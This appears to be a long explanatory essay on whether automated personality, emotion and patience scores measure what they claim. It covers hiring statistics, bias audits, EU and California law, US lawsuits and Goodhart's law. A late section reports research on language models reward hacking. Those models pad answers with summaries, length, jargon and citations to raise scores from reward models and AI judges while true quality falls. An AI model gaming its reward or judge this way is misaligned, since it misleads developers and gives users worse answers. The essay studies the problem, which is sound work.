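Suppose a trait has a true correlation of .25 with job performance. An interview program measures the trait with a reliability of .5, about the average retest correlation that Hickman and colleagues found. The employer measures performance by supervisors' ratings, for which Sackett and colleagues use a reliability of .6. The observed correlation is then .25 × √(.5 × .6), or about .14.

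Part of this loss comes from the supervisors' errors, which make the program look less predictive than it is but don't affect the employees' actual performance. With a perfect measure of performance, the correlation would be .25 × √.5, or about .18. A vendor may fairly correct for the supervisors' errors, but not for the program's own, because the employer has to choose applicants by the scores the program produces. Raising the program's reliability from .5 to .9 would raise the observed correlation only from .14 to .18, since the trait itself has only a modest relation to performance. The formula also assumes that the score measures the right trait with random errors added, so a score that partly measures loudness or lighting could do worse.

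Correlations this small are hard to detect. A study would need about 400 employees to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an observed correlation of .14 from zero. A vendor's success story from 50 hires is very weak evidence, because chance alone could easily produce a correlation of .2 in either direction.

How much a given correlation improves hiring depends on how selective the employer is. If a company hires the top tenth of applicants by score, and scores follow a bell curve, the people hired score on average 1.755 standard deviations above the average applicant. Their expected advantage in performance, also in standard deviations, is 1.755 multiplied by the correlation between score and performance.

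| Correlation with performance | Average gain, in standard deviations | Hires who perform above the applicant average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hiring by lottery) | 0 | 50% |
| .10 | 0.18 | 57% |
| .21 | 0.37 | 65% |
| .42 | 0.74 | 79% |
| .50 | 0.88 | 84% |

Suppose the jobs are in sales and one standard deviation is worth £20,000 a year in revenue. A score with a correlation of .10 would bring in about £3,500 more per hire each year than random selection, and one with a correlation of .50 about £17,500 more. A large company that hires thousands of people might gain from even the weak score if the score costs a few pounds per applicant and replaces nothing better. If the weak score replaces a structured interview, the company loses money on each hire.

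Applicants have more reason than the company to object to the weak score. At a correlation of .10, the company would reject about 87% of the applicants who would have been in its top tenth of performers, compared with 90% if it hired by lottery. The company can accept those odds because it averages over many decisions, but each applicant gets only one. The score is also far too weak to justify describing someone as unconscientious in a report.

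Machine learning can also improve a conventional test, where applicants know they are answering questions about themselves. Hilliard (2024), in *Fairness and bias in algorithmic recruitment tools*, worked with two commercial assessments, including a personality test in which applicants choose between images. Machine learning could make the test more valid than scoring it by hand, and the differences between groups of applicants were acceptable. This use of the technology is more promising than inferring personality from a CV, because the designers choose items to bring out the trait and every applicant gets the same ones. Hilliard also found that some bias-reduction methods from computer science fit poorly with good practice in psychology and with equal opportunity law. A buyer would still need to know whether the more valid scores predict job performance.

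### Careers predicted from photographs

The most striking evidence for automated personality scores comes from photographs of faces. In the paper behind the slides that quote HireVue, Guenzel and colleagues applied a neural network to photographs of 96,909 people who had earned an MBA at leading American universities between 2000 and 2023. Other researchers had trained the network on photographs of people who also answered a Big Five questionnaire. In that earlier research, the network's scores correlated with people's own answers at .14 to .36, somewhat below the .30 to .41 typical of ratings by colleagues or other acquaintances.

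Guenzel and colleagues used the scores to predict each graduate's first salary after the degree. They gave each trait the weight that best predicted pay and ranked the graduates by the result. The top fifth of men earned 8.4% more than the bottom fifth, and the top fifth of women 11.8% more. After the researchers adjusted for race, age, attractiveness, university and features of the photograph such as smiling and glasses, the gaps fell to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. The adjusted gap for men is larger than the gap between Black and white graduates in the same data. The scores had little relation to grades or test results, so they contained information that an employer would not get from a transcript.

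The sample is very large and the controls are unusually thorough, so the association is probably real. But it is small for any one person, and Guenzel and colleagues state that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained. A data company estimated the salaries from employer, position, industry, location and seniority, so they cannot show whether people who do the same job better earn more.

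The larger problem is that pay depends on how other people treat an employee. Guenzel and colleagues describe three ways a face might be related to personality. Genes may influence both, and so may hormones before and after birth. Third, other people's reactions to a face may shape personality. People tend to see someone with a "babyface" as naive and submissive, and the person may come to behave accordingly. But those reactions could also affect salary directly, without changing personality. If managers promote people who look confident, a network that detects a confident look will predict promotions, even if those people are no more confident or capable than anyone else.

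Controlling for attractiveness removes only part of this effect, because a face can look trustworthy, dominant or upper-class without being attractive. The score could then have criterion validity for pay while measuring other people's prejudices. An employer who used it to hire would repeat the discrimination that produced the salaries, and the score would continue to predict pay. In the 2026 version of the paper, Guenzel and colleagues report that people earn more when their photo-based traits match the demands of their occupation. A real link with personality would produce this pattern, but so would managers who prefer salespeople who look outgoing. Both versions warn that employers could use such scores for statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by the average of people who resemble them.

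Better outcome data could separate the two explanations. A company with remote staff could compare photo-based scores with work that nobody's impression of a face can influence. For example, it could count the insurance claims each employee settles correctly, with a computer assigning the cases and auditors checking them without knowing who handled them. If the photo scores predict salaries but not this work, they mostly reflect how managers react to faces. If they do predict this work, the company can check whether they improve predictions based on employees' answers to a Big Five questionnaire, which applicants can fill in without sending a photograph.

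## Deciding whether to use, buy or prohibit such a system

Few buyers can repeat the experiments that researchers have run on hiring tools and emotion recognition. A head teacher or personnel manager usually has only a brochure, a demonstration and a price. The vendor has the data, and the best time to ask for it is before signing the contract.

Buyers can reject some systems without collecting data or examining the software, by considering how they would use a perfectly accurate score. A school that knew every pupil's preferred learning format would still have no good reason to teach them differently. If a supermarket knew exactly which cashiers resented their manager, it might use that knowledge in ways it would not want to defend.

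### What to ask a vendor for

If a perfectly accurate score would be useful, the buyer needs to know how much less accurate the system's actual score is. Five documents cover most of the evidence.

| Document | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the construct, with the uses the vendor advises against | Whether vendor and buyer mean the same thing by "patience" or "conscientiousness" | That the software measures it |
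| Source of the labels: who gave them, what question they answered, how often they disagreed | Whether the model learned from actors' instructions, observers' impressions, self-reports or results at work | That the labels are correct |
| Retest figures for the same people with new recordings, devices and file formats | How much a score moves when the person has not changed | What the stable part of the score measures |
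| A study of later outcomes, preferably in the buyer's own setting | Whether people with higher scores go on to do better | Why they do better, or whether the same holds in another job |
| Results by group | Whether pass rates, stability and prediction differ between groups | That the tool works for anyone, if the vendor reports only pass rates |

Vendors can meet some of these requests too easily. Scoring the same file twice gives near-perfect retest figures, as happened with two hiring tools, so the buyer should ask for retest figures from new recordings of the same people. The buyer should also ask vendors to report any accuracy figure alongside the accuracy of always guessing the most common category.

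The American Civil Liberties Union's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) shows what a useful summary might look like. The ACLU, a civil rights organisation, has challenged these tests, which the consulting company Aon sells to employers. The card for gridChallenge, a game-based test of mental ability, cites Aon's own finding that white test-takers scored highest on average and Black test-takers lowest. It also records that outsiders don't know whether Aon or its customers have checked how the test affects disabled people. An opponent of the product wrote the card, but a buyer could ask any vendor to fill in the same headings, and any left blank would show where evidence is missing.

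Evidence from the buyer's own setting is the hardest to get. An employer that hires 60 people a year would need nearly seven years to hire the 400 employees needed to detect a correlation of .14. It can instead ask for studies of the same job at other companies and check that the tasks are similar. A larger employer can run a silent trial, in which the software scores every applicant but recruiters never see the scores. If recruiters saw them, they might reject the low scorers, whose job performance would then be missing from the results.

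The buyer's decision should depend on what is wrong with the evidence. If a person's score changes with the file format, the buyer should not use the scores to make decisions about individuals. If a score is stable and predicts job performance but nobody knows what it measures, the buyer might use it under a neutral name. If the relevant study is missing, the buyer can offer the vendor a trial with a right to cancel. A trial makes little sense if good studies have already failed to find the effect.

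### What a bias audit can miss

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest share among the groups to get an impact ratio. If the tool produces a score instead of a decision, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

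Suppose a vendor sells a program that ignores the application and draws a random number from 0 to 100. If 600 men and 400 women apply, about 300 men and 200 women will score above the median. Both rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00, the best possible result. The program can pass because random scores are equal across groups on average, and the law does not require the auditor to check whether scores are stable or predict anything.

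Chance can still produce a bad ratio in a small group. If a group has 30 applicants, the random program will select less than four-fifths of the expected number about one time in ten. American regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, although Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

A useful test can also have a worse impact ratio than the random one. If a translation agency tests applicants' French, and one group has had less chance to study it, the ratio might be 0.7 even though the test measures what the job requires. The audit should report this gap, but the agency needs other evidence to decide whether the test is justified.

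A score can pass men and women at equal rates and still be unfair if it predicts performance less well for one group. Suppose a score correlates .42 with performance among men and zero among women, and an employer hires the top-scoring tenth of each. By the calculation used earlier for hiring tests, about 79% of the men hired would be better than the average male applicant, but only 50% of the women hired would be better than the average female applicant. The impact ratio would still be 1.00, even though capable women would be no more likely to be hired than less capable women. The buyer therefore needs retest and prediction figures for each group.

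The law's categories also leave out age and disability, which are central to the main American lawsuits over hiring software. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day and mentions a December 2025 audit in which the state comptroller criticized the law's enforcement. A bias audit is still worth having, because a stable and predictive score can discriminate, but the audit cannot replace the other evidence.

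### The EU ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Recital 44, part of the Act's preamble, gives two reasons for the prohibition. The first is that the science is weak. Emotional expression varies between cultures and situations, and even within one person over time, and the systems have limited reliability, specificity and generalisability. The second is that employers have more power than workers, and schools more than pupils, which makes an intrusive system more likely to lead to unfair treatment.

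The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban on emotion recognition in Article 5(1)(f) to systems that use biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the face, the voice or the rhythm of typing. The article itself does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of emotion recognition does. The ban therefore covers software that analyses an employee's voice for anger, but not software that analyses the wording of the employee's emails for it. The guidelines treat job applicants as part of the workplace and customers as outside it, so a call centre may analyse its callers' voices for anger but not its agents'. The vendor of Calmline, the hypothetical patience-scoring program, would need legal advice on whether patience counts as an emotion.

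Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions under the Act, so a camera may warn a lorry driver who is falling asleep. Software may also report that someone is smiling, provided it does not infer that the person is happy.

The ban has exceptions for medical reasons, such as therapy, and for safety reasons. The Commission reads both narrowly. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. General monitoring of workers' stress does not count as medical, even if the employer calls it a wellbeing programme. A system that the ban does not cover is still high-risk, and subject to separate duties, if it infers emotions from biometric data.

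Recruitment tools, including those that score personality, are also high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, keep technical records, declare the system's accuracy and allow for human oversight. They will also have to document their assumptions about what the training data measure. This last duty is the nearest the Act comes to requiring construct validity, but the Act does not specify which labels accuracy must be measured against, so Calmline's vendor could still declare its accuracy against supervisors' opinions.

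These duties were originally due on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The ban on inferring emotions has applied throughout.

Learning-style software can fall outside most of these rules. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate what pupils have learned and use the results to steer their lessons. Tutoring software that adapts to pupils' prior knowledge probably fits that description, while software that relies on a questionnaire about their preferences may not, so the product with better scientific support could face the heavier duties.

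### California's AB 1883

As enacted, California's AB 1883 prohibits public and private employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect data on the activity of their nervous systems (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, together with other laws on AI at work (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

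| | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | California AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Workers, job applicants, pupils and students | Employees; the text does not name applicants |
| Data covered | Biometric data | Employee data in general, including communications |
| Exceptions | Medical and safety reasons | Some federal aerospace and defence work; a safety clause of uncertain scope |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500 per violation, in addition to other remedies |
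| In effect from | 2 February 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

The California law defines data more broadly than the EU ban, so it covers software that scans employees' messages for frustration, which the EU ban does not. The aerospace and defence exemption applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract.

The safety clause is harder to interpret. It allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. On one reading, this permits emotion recognition whenever its purpose is safety. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026), writing before the governor signed, read it more narrowly, as allowing safety tools only if they avoid the prohibited uses. An employer that wants to monitor crane operators for panic would be taking a risk by relying on the broader reading.

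The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Earlier drafts also let employees sue. The final version does not, but an employee may still receive the penalty. Barnes & Thornburg points out that the $500 penalty could add up quickly if regulators count each employee or each use as a separate violation. A company with 200 monitored employees could owe up to $100,000 for one violation per employee, or up to $25 million for one violation per employee on each of 250 working days.

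### American testing law and the current cases

In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, that an employer could not use tests that excluded Black applicants at a higher rate unless the tests related to the job. Congress wrote this principle, known as disparate impact, into federal law in 1991. Applicants first have to show that a test has an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, applicants can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

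The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978, described how employers could defend such a test. Sales brochures and testimonials did not count as evidence of validity, and employers could not defend a personality test just by showing that its questions resembled the job. They needed evidence that scores predicted performance, or that the test measured a trait important for the work. These are good standards for any buyer, but the law normally applies them only after someone has found that a test affects groups unequally. They would therefore not apply to the random-number program, which passes the New York audit for the same reason.

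Federal enforcement has also weakened. Executive Order 14281 directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment discrimination laws, to remove disparate-impact claims from its work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The order does not repeal those laws, so applicants can still sue.

The most prominent case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against a company whose software screens job applicants for employers. The court rejected the claim that Workday is an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' agent because they had plausibly handed it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarises the reasoning. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim as a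 group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) explains that this step requires little proof.

Judge Rita Lin allowed more claims against Workday to proceed in June 2026. One alleges that the company's software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history. Workday told Reuters that the claims are false and that its tools consider only job qualifications (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

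More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. The features in dispute mainly compare applications with job postings, so the case is unlikely to establish whether personality scores are valid.

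In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The court also held that Workday could not be forced to produce applicants' data, because under its contracts the employers own it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). A buyer who waits for a dispute may therefore never see the vendor's tests, and may be the only party with the records needed to check the tool. The contract should require the vendor to supply its test results, and the employer should keep applicants' scores alongside later performance ratings.

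In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), the ACLU asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon for advertising its tests as "bias-free" and having "no adverse impact". It argued that ADEPT-15, Aon's personality questionnaire, asks about characteristics closely tied to autism, depression and anxiety, and that Aon's video interview tool builds on the same test. This objection would hold even if the questionnaire were shown to measure its traits well. A more accurate measure of anxious temperament would exclude anxious people more consistently, so the employer also has to show that the job requires calm.

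After the EEOC dismissed his charge, applicant Dustin Jones sued Aon and the employer MarketStar in December 2025. The *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025) alleges that MarketStar used these tests to reject applicants without validating the tests for its own jobs. Whether or not this is true, a buyer should have such a validation study on file.

In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate the testing company Criteria over Emotify, a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the exercise closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism. Emotify also needs an answer key, but a scowl has no single correct interpretation, so an applicant who reads it as concentration could lose marks if the key lists anger. The EU ban would probably not cover Emotify, because it tests how applicants read other people's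 emotions and does not infer the applicants' own.

### Requiring proof or banning the use

A validity requirement lets a regulator reject bad products and keep good ones. It also gives vendors a reason to run the missing studies, and it can adapt as the evidence improves. This approach suits hiring tests because employers have a legitimate interest in knowing who can do the job, and a better test usually helps capable applicants too.

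Allowing a system once its vendor has proved that it works depends on someone competent checking the proof. A vendor can choose a label that is easy to predict, report a small study or test only cooperative volunteers, and individual applicants cannot check for any of this. A ban is easier to enforce because the regulator only has to establish what the software is for.

A harder objection to relying on validity is that accurate emotion recognition could be more dangerous at work than inaccurate emotion recognition. A camera that measured feelings perfectly would show a manager who was angry about a pay freeze, who feared an inspection and who cheered up when a union organiser walked in. Employees can now hide such feelings by staying polite, and the camera would take that protection away. If the camera were inaccurate, employees could at least dispute its readings, and managers might learn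 to ignore them.

Inaccurate readings also do harm. People can lose their jobs over feelings they never had, and managers may trust the readings for years before noticing the errors. Whether accurate or inaccurate readings are worse depends on what the employer does with the score, but greater accuracy mostly replaces one harm with the other. That is a good reason to ban routine emotion monitoring of workers whatever the state of the science. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) also starts from privacy, which it argues people should not have to give up for a job. A ban based only on weak science would lose its justification once the science improved.

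Opponents reply that bans also stop useful tools. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) complained that AB 1883 would severely restrict safety and management tools such as productivity monitoring. That complaint is too broad, because the enacted law restricts productivity tools only if they infer emotions or collect neural data. Opponents have a stronger case on assistive technology. An autistic employee might want glasses that suggest when a colleague is annoyed. In Europe, those glasses would have to qualify for the medical exception because they would infer a co-worker's emotion from biometric data. Glasses that only describe a frown would not need the exception. California's ban covers tools that an employer uses on employees, so it probably doesn't cover glasses that an employee buys for personal use.

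Safety exceptions need a validity requirement most, because people may rely on the tool when they are in danger. A company could plausibly claim a safety purpose under EU law for monitoring its test drivers with the kind of facial software that missed passengers' discomfort in the driving simulator. Regulators should ask the company for evidence that the software detects real distress in the people it will monitor, and does so better than a brake sensor.

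## What optimization does to a poor measure

More data and a larger network usually improve a model's agreement with its labels. Whether its output also gets closer to the construct, such as a driver's distress, depends on what the labels contain and on what people do once the scores affect them.

Suppose Calmline, the hypothetical program that scores call-centre agents for patience, uses supervisors' judgments as its labels, and those judgments correlate only .20 with how patient the agents really are.

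### The ceiling set by the label

If Calmline can learn about patience only through those verdicts, its correlation with patience is the product of two others:

r(score, construct) = r(score, label) × r(label, construct)

If the scores correlate .60 with the verdicts, and the verdicts correlate .20 with patience, the scores correlate .60 × .20 = .12 with patience. Years of engineering might raise the correlation between scores and verdicts to .95, and the scores would then correlate .19 with patience.

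The formula assumes that, among calls with the same verdict, Calmline's scores have no linear relation to patience. Without that assumption, the two known correlations only limit the range of possible values for the third.

| Fit to the verdicts | Correlation with patience, assuming independence | Possible range without the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| .60 | .12 | −.66 to .90 |
| .95 | .19 | −.12 to .50 |
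| 1.00 | .20 | .20 |

A better fit to the verdicts narrows the range around a low value. At a perfect fit, the assumption no longer matters because the scores and the verdicts are interchangeable. In the hiring research that used recorded interviews, raters' judgements of conscientiousness correlated only .09 with interviewees' own answers, so the scores of a program that copied those raters perfectly would also correlate .09 with those answers.

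A model can do better than this assumption implies. *Who Said What* (2017) describes a network trained to read handwritten digits from deliberately corrupted labels. It misread 1.01% of new digits when the training labels were all correct, 2.29% when half were wrong, and only 8.23% when 80% were wrong. The network could still learn from the digits themselves, and the wrong labels followed no pattern. Random errors pull a network in different directions during training and tend to cancel out, as *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) explains, while correct labels all pull the same way.

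People's labelling errors are rarely completely random. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) points out that human mistakes in labelling text depend on the text, so a model can learn the mistakes too. For example, a supervisor who mistakes slow speech for patience will make the same mistake on many calls.

A very good fit to a weak label is a warning sign. If the supervisors' errors were random, no program could predict them, and even a perfect detector of patience would correlate only .20 with their verdicts on new calls. A program that reaches a correlation of .95 must be detecting something else that supervisors consistently respond to.

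### Learning the wrong part of the label

Suppose the verdicts correlate .90 with slow speech and .20 with patience, and that slow speech and patience are unrelated. Three programs would then perform as follows.

| What the program detects | Correlation with the verdicts | Correlation with patience |
|---|---|---|
| Slowness only | .90 | 0 |
| Patience only | .20 | 1.00 |
| Both, weighted to fit the verdicts best | .92 | .22 |

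A developer who chose among these programs by accuracy would discard the only one that measures patience well. Adding patience to a program that already detects slowness improves the fit by just .02, so training does little to make the program measure anything beyond slowness. The ceiling formula gives .18 for the slowness detector's correlation with patience, which is too high.

Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that often rely on incidental associations and work poorly on data from elsewhere. It cites a study in which reading-comprehension models could still give the right answers after the words of the text were shuffled. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists models that diagnosed pneumonia partly from marks identifying the hospital, and others that judged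 the sentiment of a text from the distribution of very common words.

A network can learn a cue instead of the construct even when the cue is no better at predicting the label. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks still relied on certain cues over others. The researchers attribute this to simplicity, because far more of the settings a network could end up with use a simple cue than a complex one. Speaking speed is a single number for each call, whereas recognising patience requires interpreting what the caller said and how the agent replied. A network would probably learn speed first even if both predicted the verdicts equally well.

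Poor psychological labels make shortcuts harder to find. In the pneumonia example, the diagnoses used as labels can be correct, and images from a new hospital will expose the shortcut. Calmline's cue, slow speech, is part of the label, so if supervisors at another call centre also mistake slowness for patience, Calmline will look just as accurate there. Its developers need calls in which slowness and patience don't occur together, such as those where agents talk fast but stay calm or insult callers slowly, and someone other than the supervisors to judge them.

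### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Using a measure can also make it worse. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments rely on them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops tracking its goal once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The table applies them to Calmline.

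| Variant | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses errors that happened to be favourable | Some of the top-scoring agents merely had pleasant callers that week |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a range where the usual relation no longer holds | Agents who rarely interrupt tend to be patient, but those who never do have stopped listening |
| Causal | An intervention changes the score without changing the goal | A manager has the phone system add a pause before every reply |
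| Adversarial | People with aims of their own respond to the measure | Agents slow down to earn a bonus |

The regressional form of Goodhart's law is the mildest, but Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable because every inexact measure contains some error. Suppose a score is patience plus random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Agents who score 20 points above average will then be, on average, 10 points above average in patience. The score overstates their patience, but choosing higher scorers still yields more patient agents.

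The causal and adversarial forms can remove the benefit entirely, because people tend to raise a score in the easiest way available. Suppose Calmline's score rises by 10 points for each standard deviation of slower speech and by 2 points for each standard deviation of patience. If the two are unrelated and nothing else affects the score, it correlates about .20 with patience. An agent who wants 10 more points could become five standard deviations more patient or speak one standard deviation more slowly. The first is hardly possible, while the second might take an afternoon of practice.

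If every agent slows down equally, the average score rises by 10 points while patience and the ranking of agents stay the same. A manager would be wrong to report the increase as progress, but the score is still as useful for comparing agents as it was before. If a random half of the agents slow down by two standard deviations and the others don't, the correlation with patience falls from .20 to .14, because the score now also reflects which agents learned to raise it by slowing down.

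### Language models trained against a score

Developers of language models often apply this pressure deliberately. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, whether the aim is accuracy, approval or warmth. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with three possible answers to a question, scored with a weight of .6 on true quality and .4 on irrelevant appeal.

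| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Irrelevant appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | .9 | .2 | .62 |
| B | 49% | .6 | .3 | .48 |
| C | 2% | .4 | 1.0 | .64 |

The score looks sound in everyday use because it ranks A above B and C is rare. Suppose the developer has the model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The averages can be calculated from the table.

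| Answers to choose from | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .55 | .74 |
| 4 | .61 | .84 |
| 10 | .62 | .81 |
| 100 | .64 | .47 |

A little selection helps, because it replaces B with A. With more selection, C becomes likely to appear among the candidates, and it wins whenever it does. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score cannot tell when to stop.

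Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall in real models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a substitute for people. Its preferences served as labels for smaller reward models, and the researchers then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score, which they call the gold reward, first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the results fitted a simple formula:

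gold reward = d × (α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results, though training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped.

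Well-behaved random error cannot explain the decline, because under the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the gold reward would keep rising with the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing the measure further can be useless for the goal or harmful to it, depending on how common very large errors are. Answer C is an error of the harmful kind, very large but rare in ordinary use.

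In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Over this 500-fold increase, the square root of the logarithm grows by only about 40%. The pattern held even when random noise had reversed 33.6% of the labels. This is encouraging for developers whose labels are noisy but measure the right thing. It does not help Calmline, because more verdicts from the same supervisors would only train it to reproduce their mistake more precisely.

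Many developers now replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge and had a stronger judge grade answers to new questions every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. One easy way to gain points, they note, is to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the "well-organized" criterion whatever the content.

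One remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raises the score. This does not fix the rubric itself, but it made the decline smaller. On science questions, the largest model's score from the stronger judge fell 16.4 to 18.0 points from its peak with this method, compared with 21.5 points without it.

A better judge doesn't repair a poor measure. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the share of newly credited criteria that had been credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak medical judge. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Yet judges comparing answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the rubric's content, which rewarded completeness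 more directly than it penalised long-winded, inaccurate or irrelevant passages. In Messick's terms, the rubric underrepresents the construct. All these judges are AI models, so they may share mistakes that human experts would notice.

Changing length and style is often the easiest way for a model to raise its score. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an experiment in which training a model only to write longer answers worked about as well as training it against a reward model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose answers gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words during training. Its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

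Such a decline is common but not inevitable. If a score is wrong by the same amount for every answer, it still ranks the answers correctly, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that an imperfect measure can be safe to optimize. True quality may also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Checking the Checkers* mentions an experiment that planted eight biases in AI judges. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two. Developers therefore need to test a measure by optimizing for it and checking the results with a second measure not used in training. Collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model also helps, but less each time, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

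### When people respond to the score

Job applicants can adjust their behavior to a score even when no algorithm is being trained on it. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they believe an AI will assess them. They do so because they expect an AI to value analysis.

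In one study, researchers advertised two otherwise identical freelance jobs. Applicants who learned that an AI would assess them rated themselves 4.41 on a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human. The platform did not allow strictly random assignment, but controlled experiments gave similar results. In one, participants averaged 5.85 on a different seven-point scale when an AI was assessing them, 5.60 when a human was and 5.42 when nobody was.

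These shifts are modest, but they matter near a cut-off. With a threshold of 6 in that experiment, 27% of participants would have passed only under AI assessment. The figure probably overstates the effect, because some people would reach the threshold just by answering slightly differently the second time. A comparison group that faced the same kind of assessor twice would show how many. The effect also depended on what people believed. When participants first wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, they no longer presented themselves as more analytical.

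Applicants who adjust their answers change their score but not the trait. A label can also change the person it describes. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for cases where people respond to how others classify them, after which the classification may fit better, fit worse or need revising. If a program labels a pupil a visual learner, the pupil may choose diagrams, avoid long texts and fall behind in reading. Next year's questionnaire will then show a stronger preference for pictures, which will seem to confirm the original label.

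Moser and Zumbach's experiment with false style labels gives some evidence for the first step, but it doesn't show whether a label changes how pupils study years later. That would require randomly assigning labels to pupils and following them for years.

Computer scientists call a related problem performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the outcome it is about. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender who may charge higher interest to someone whom a model rates as likely to default, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. If Calmline sends the angriest callers to its most "patient" agents, those agents may receive more complaints than anyone else, and the score will look worse than it was.

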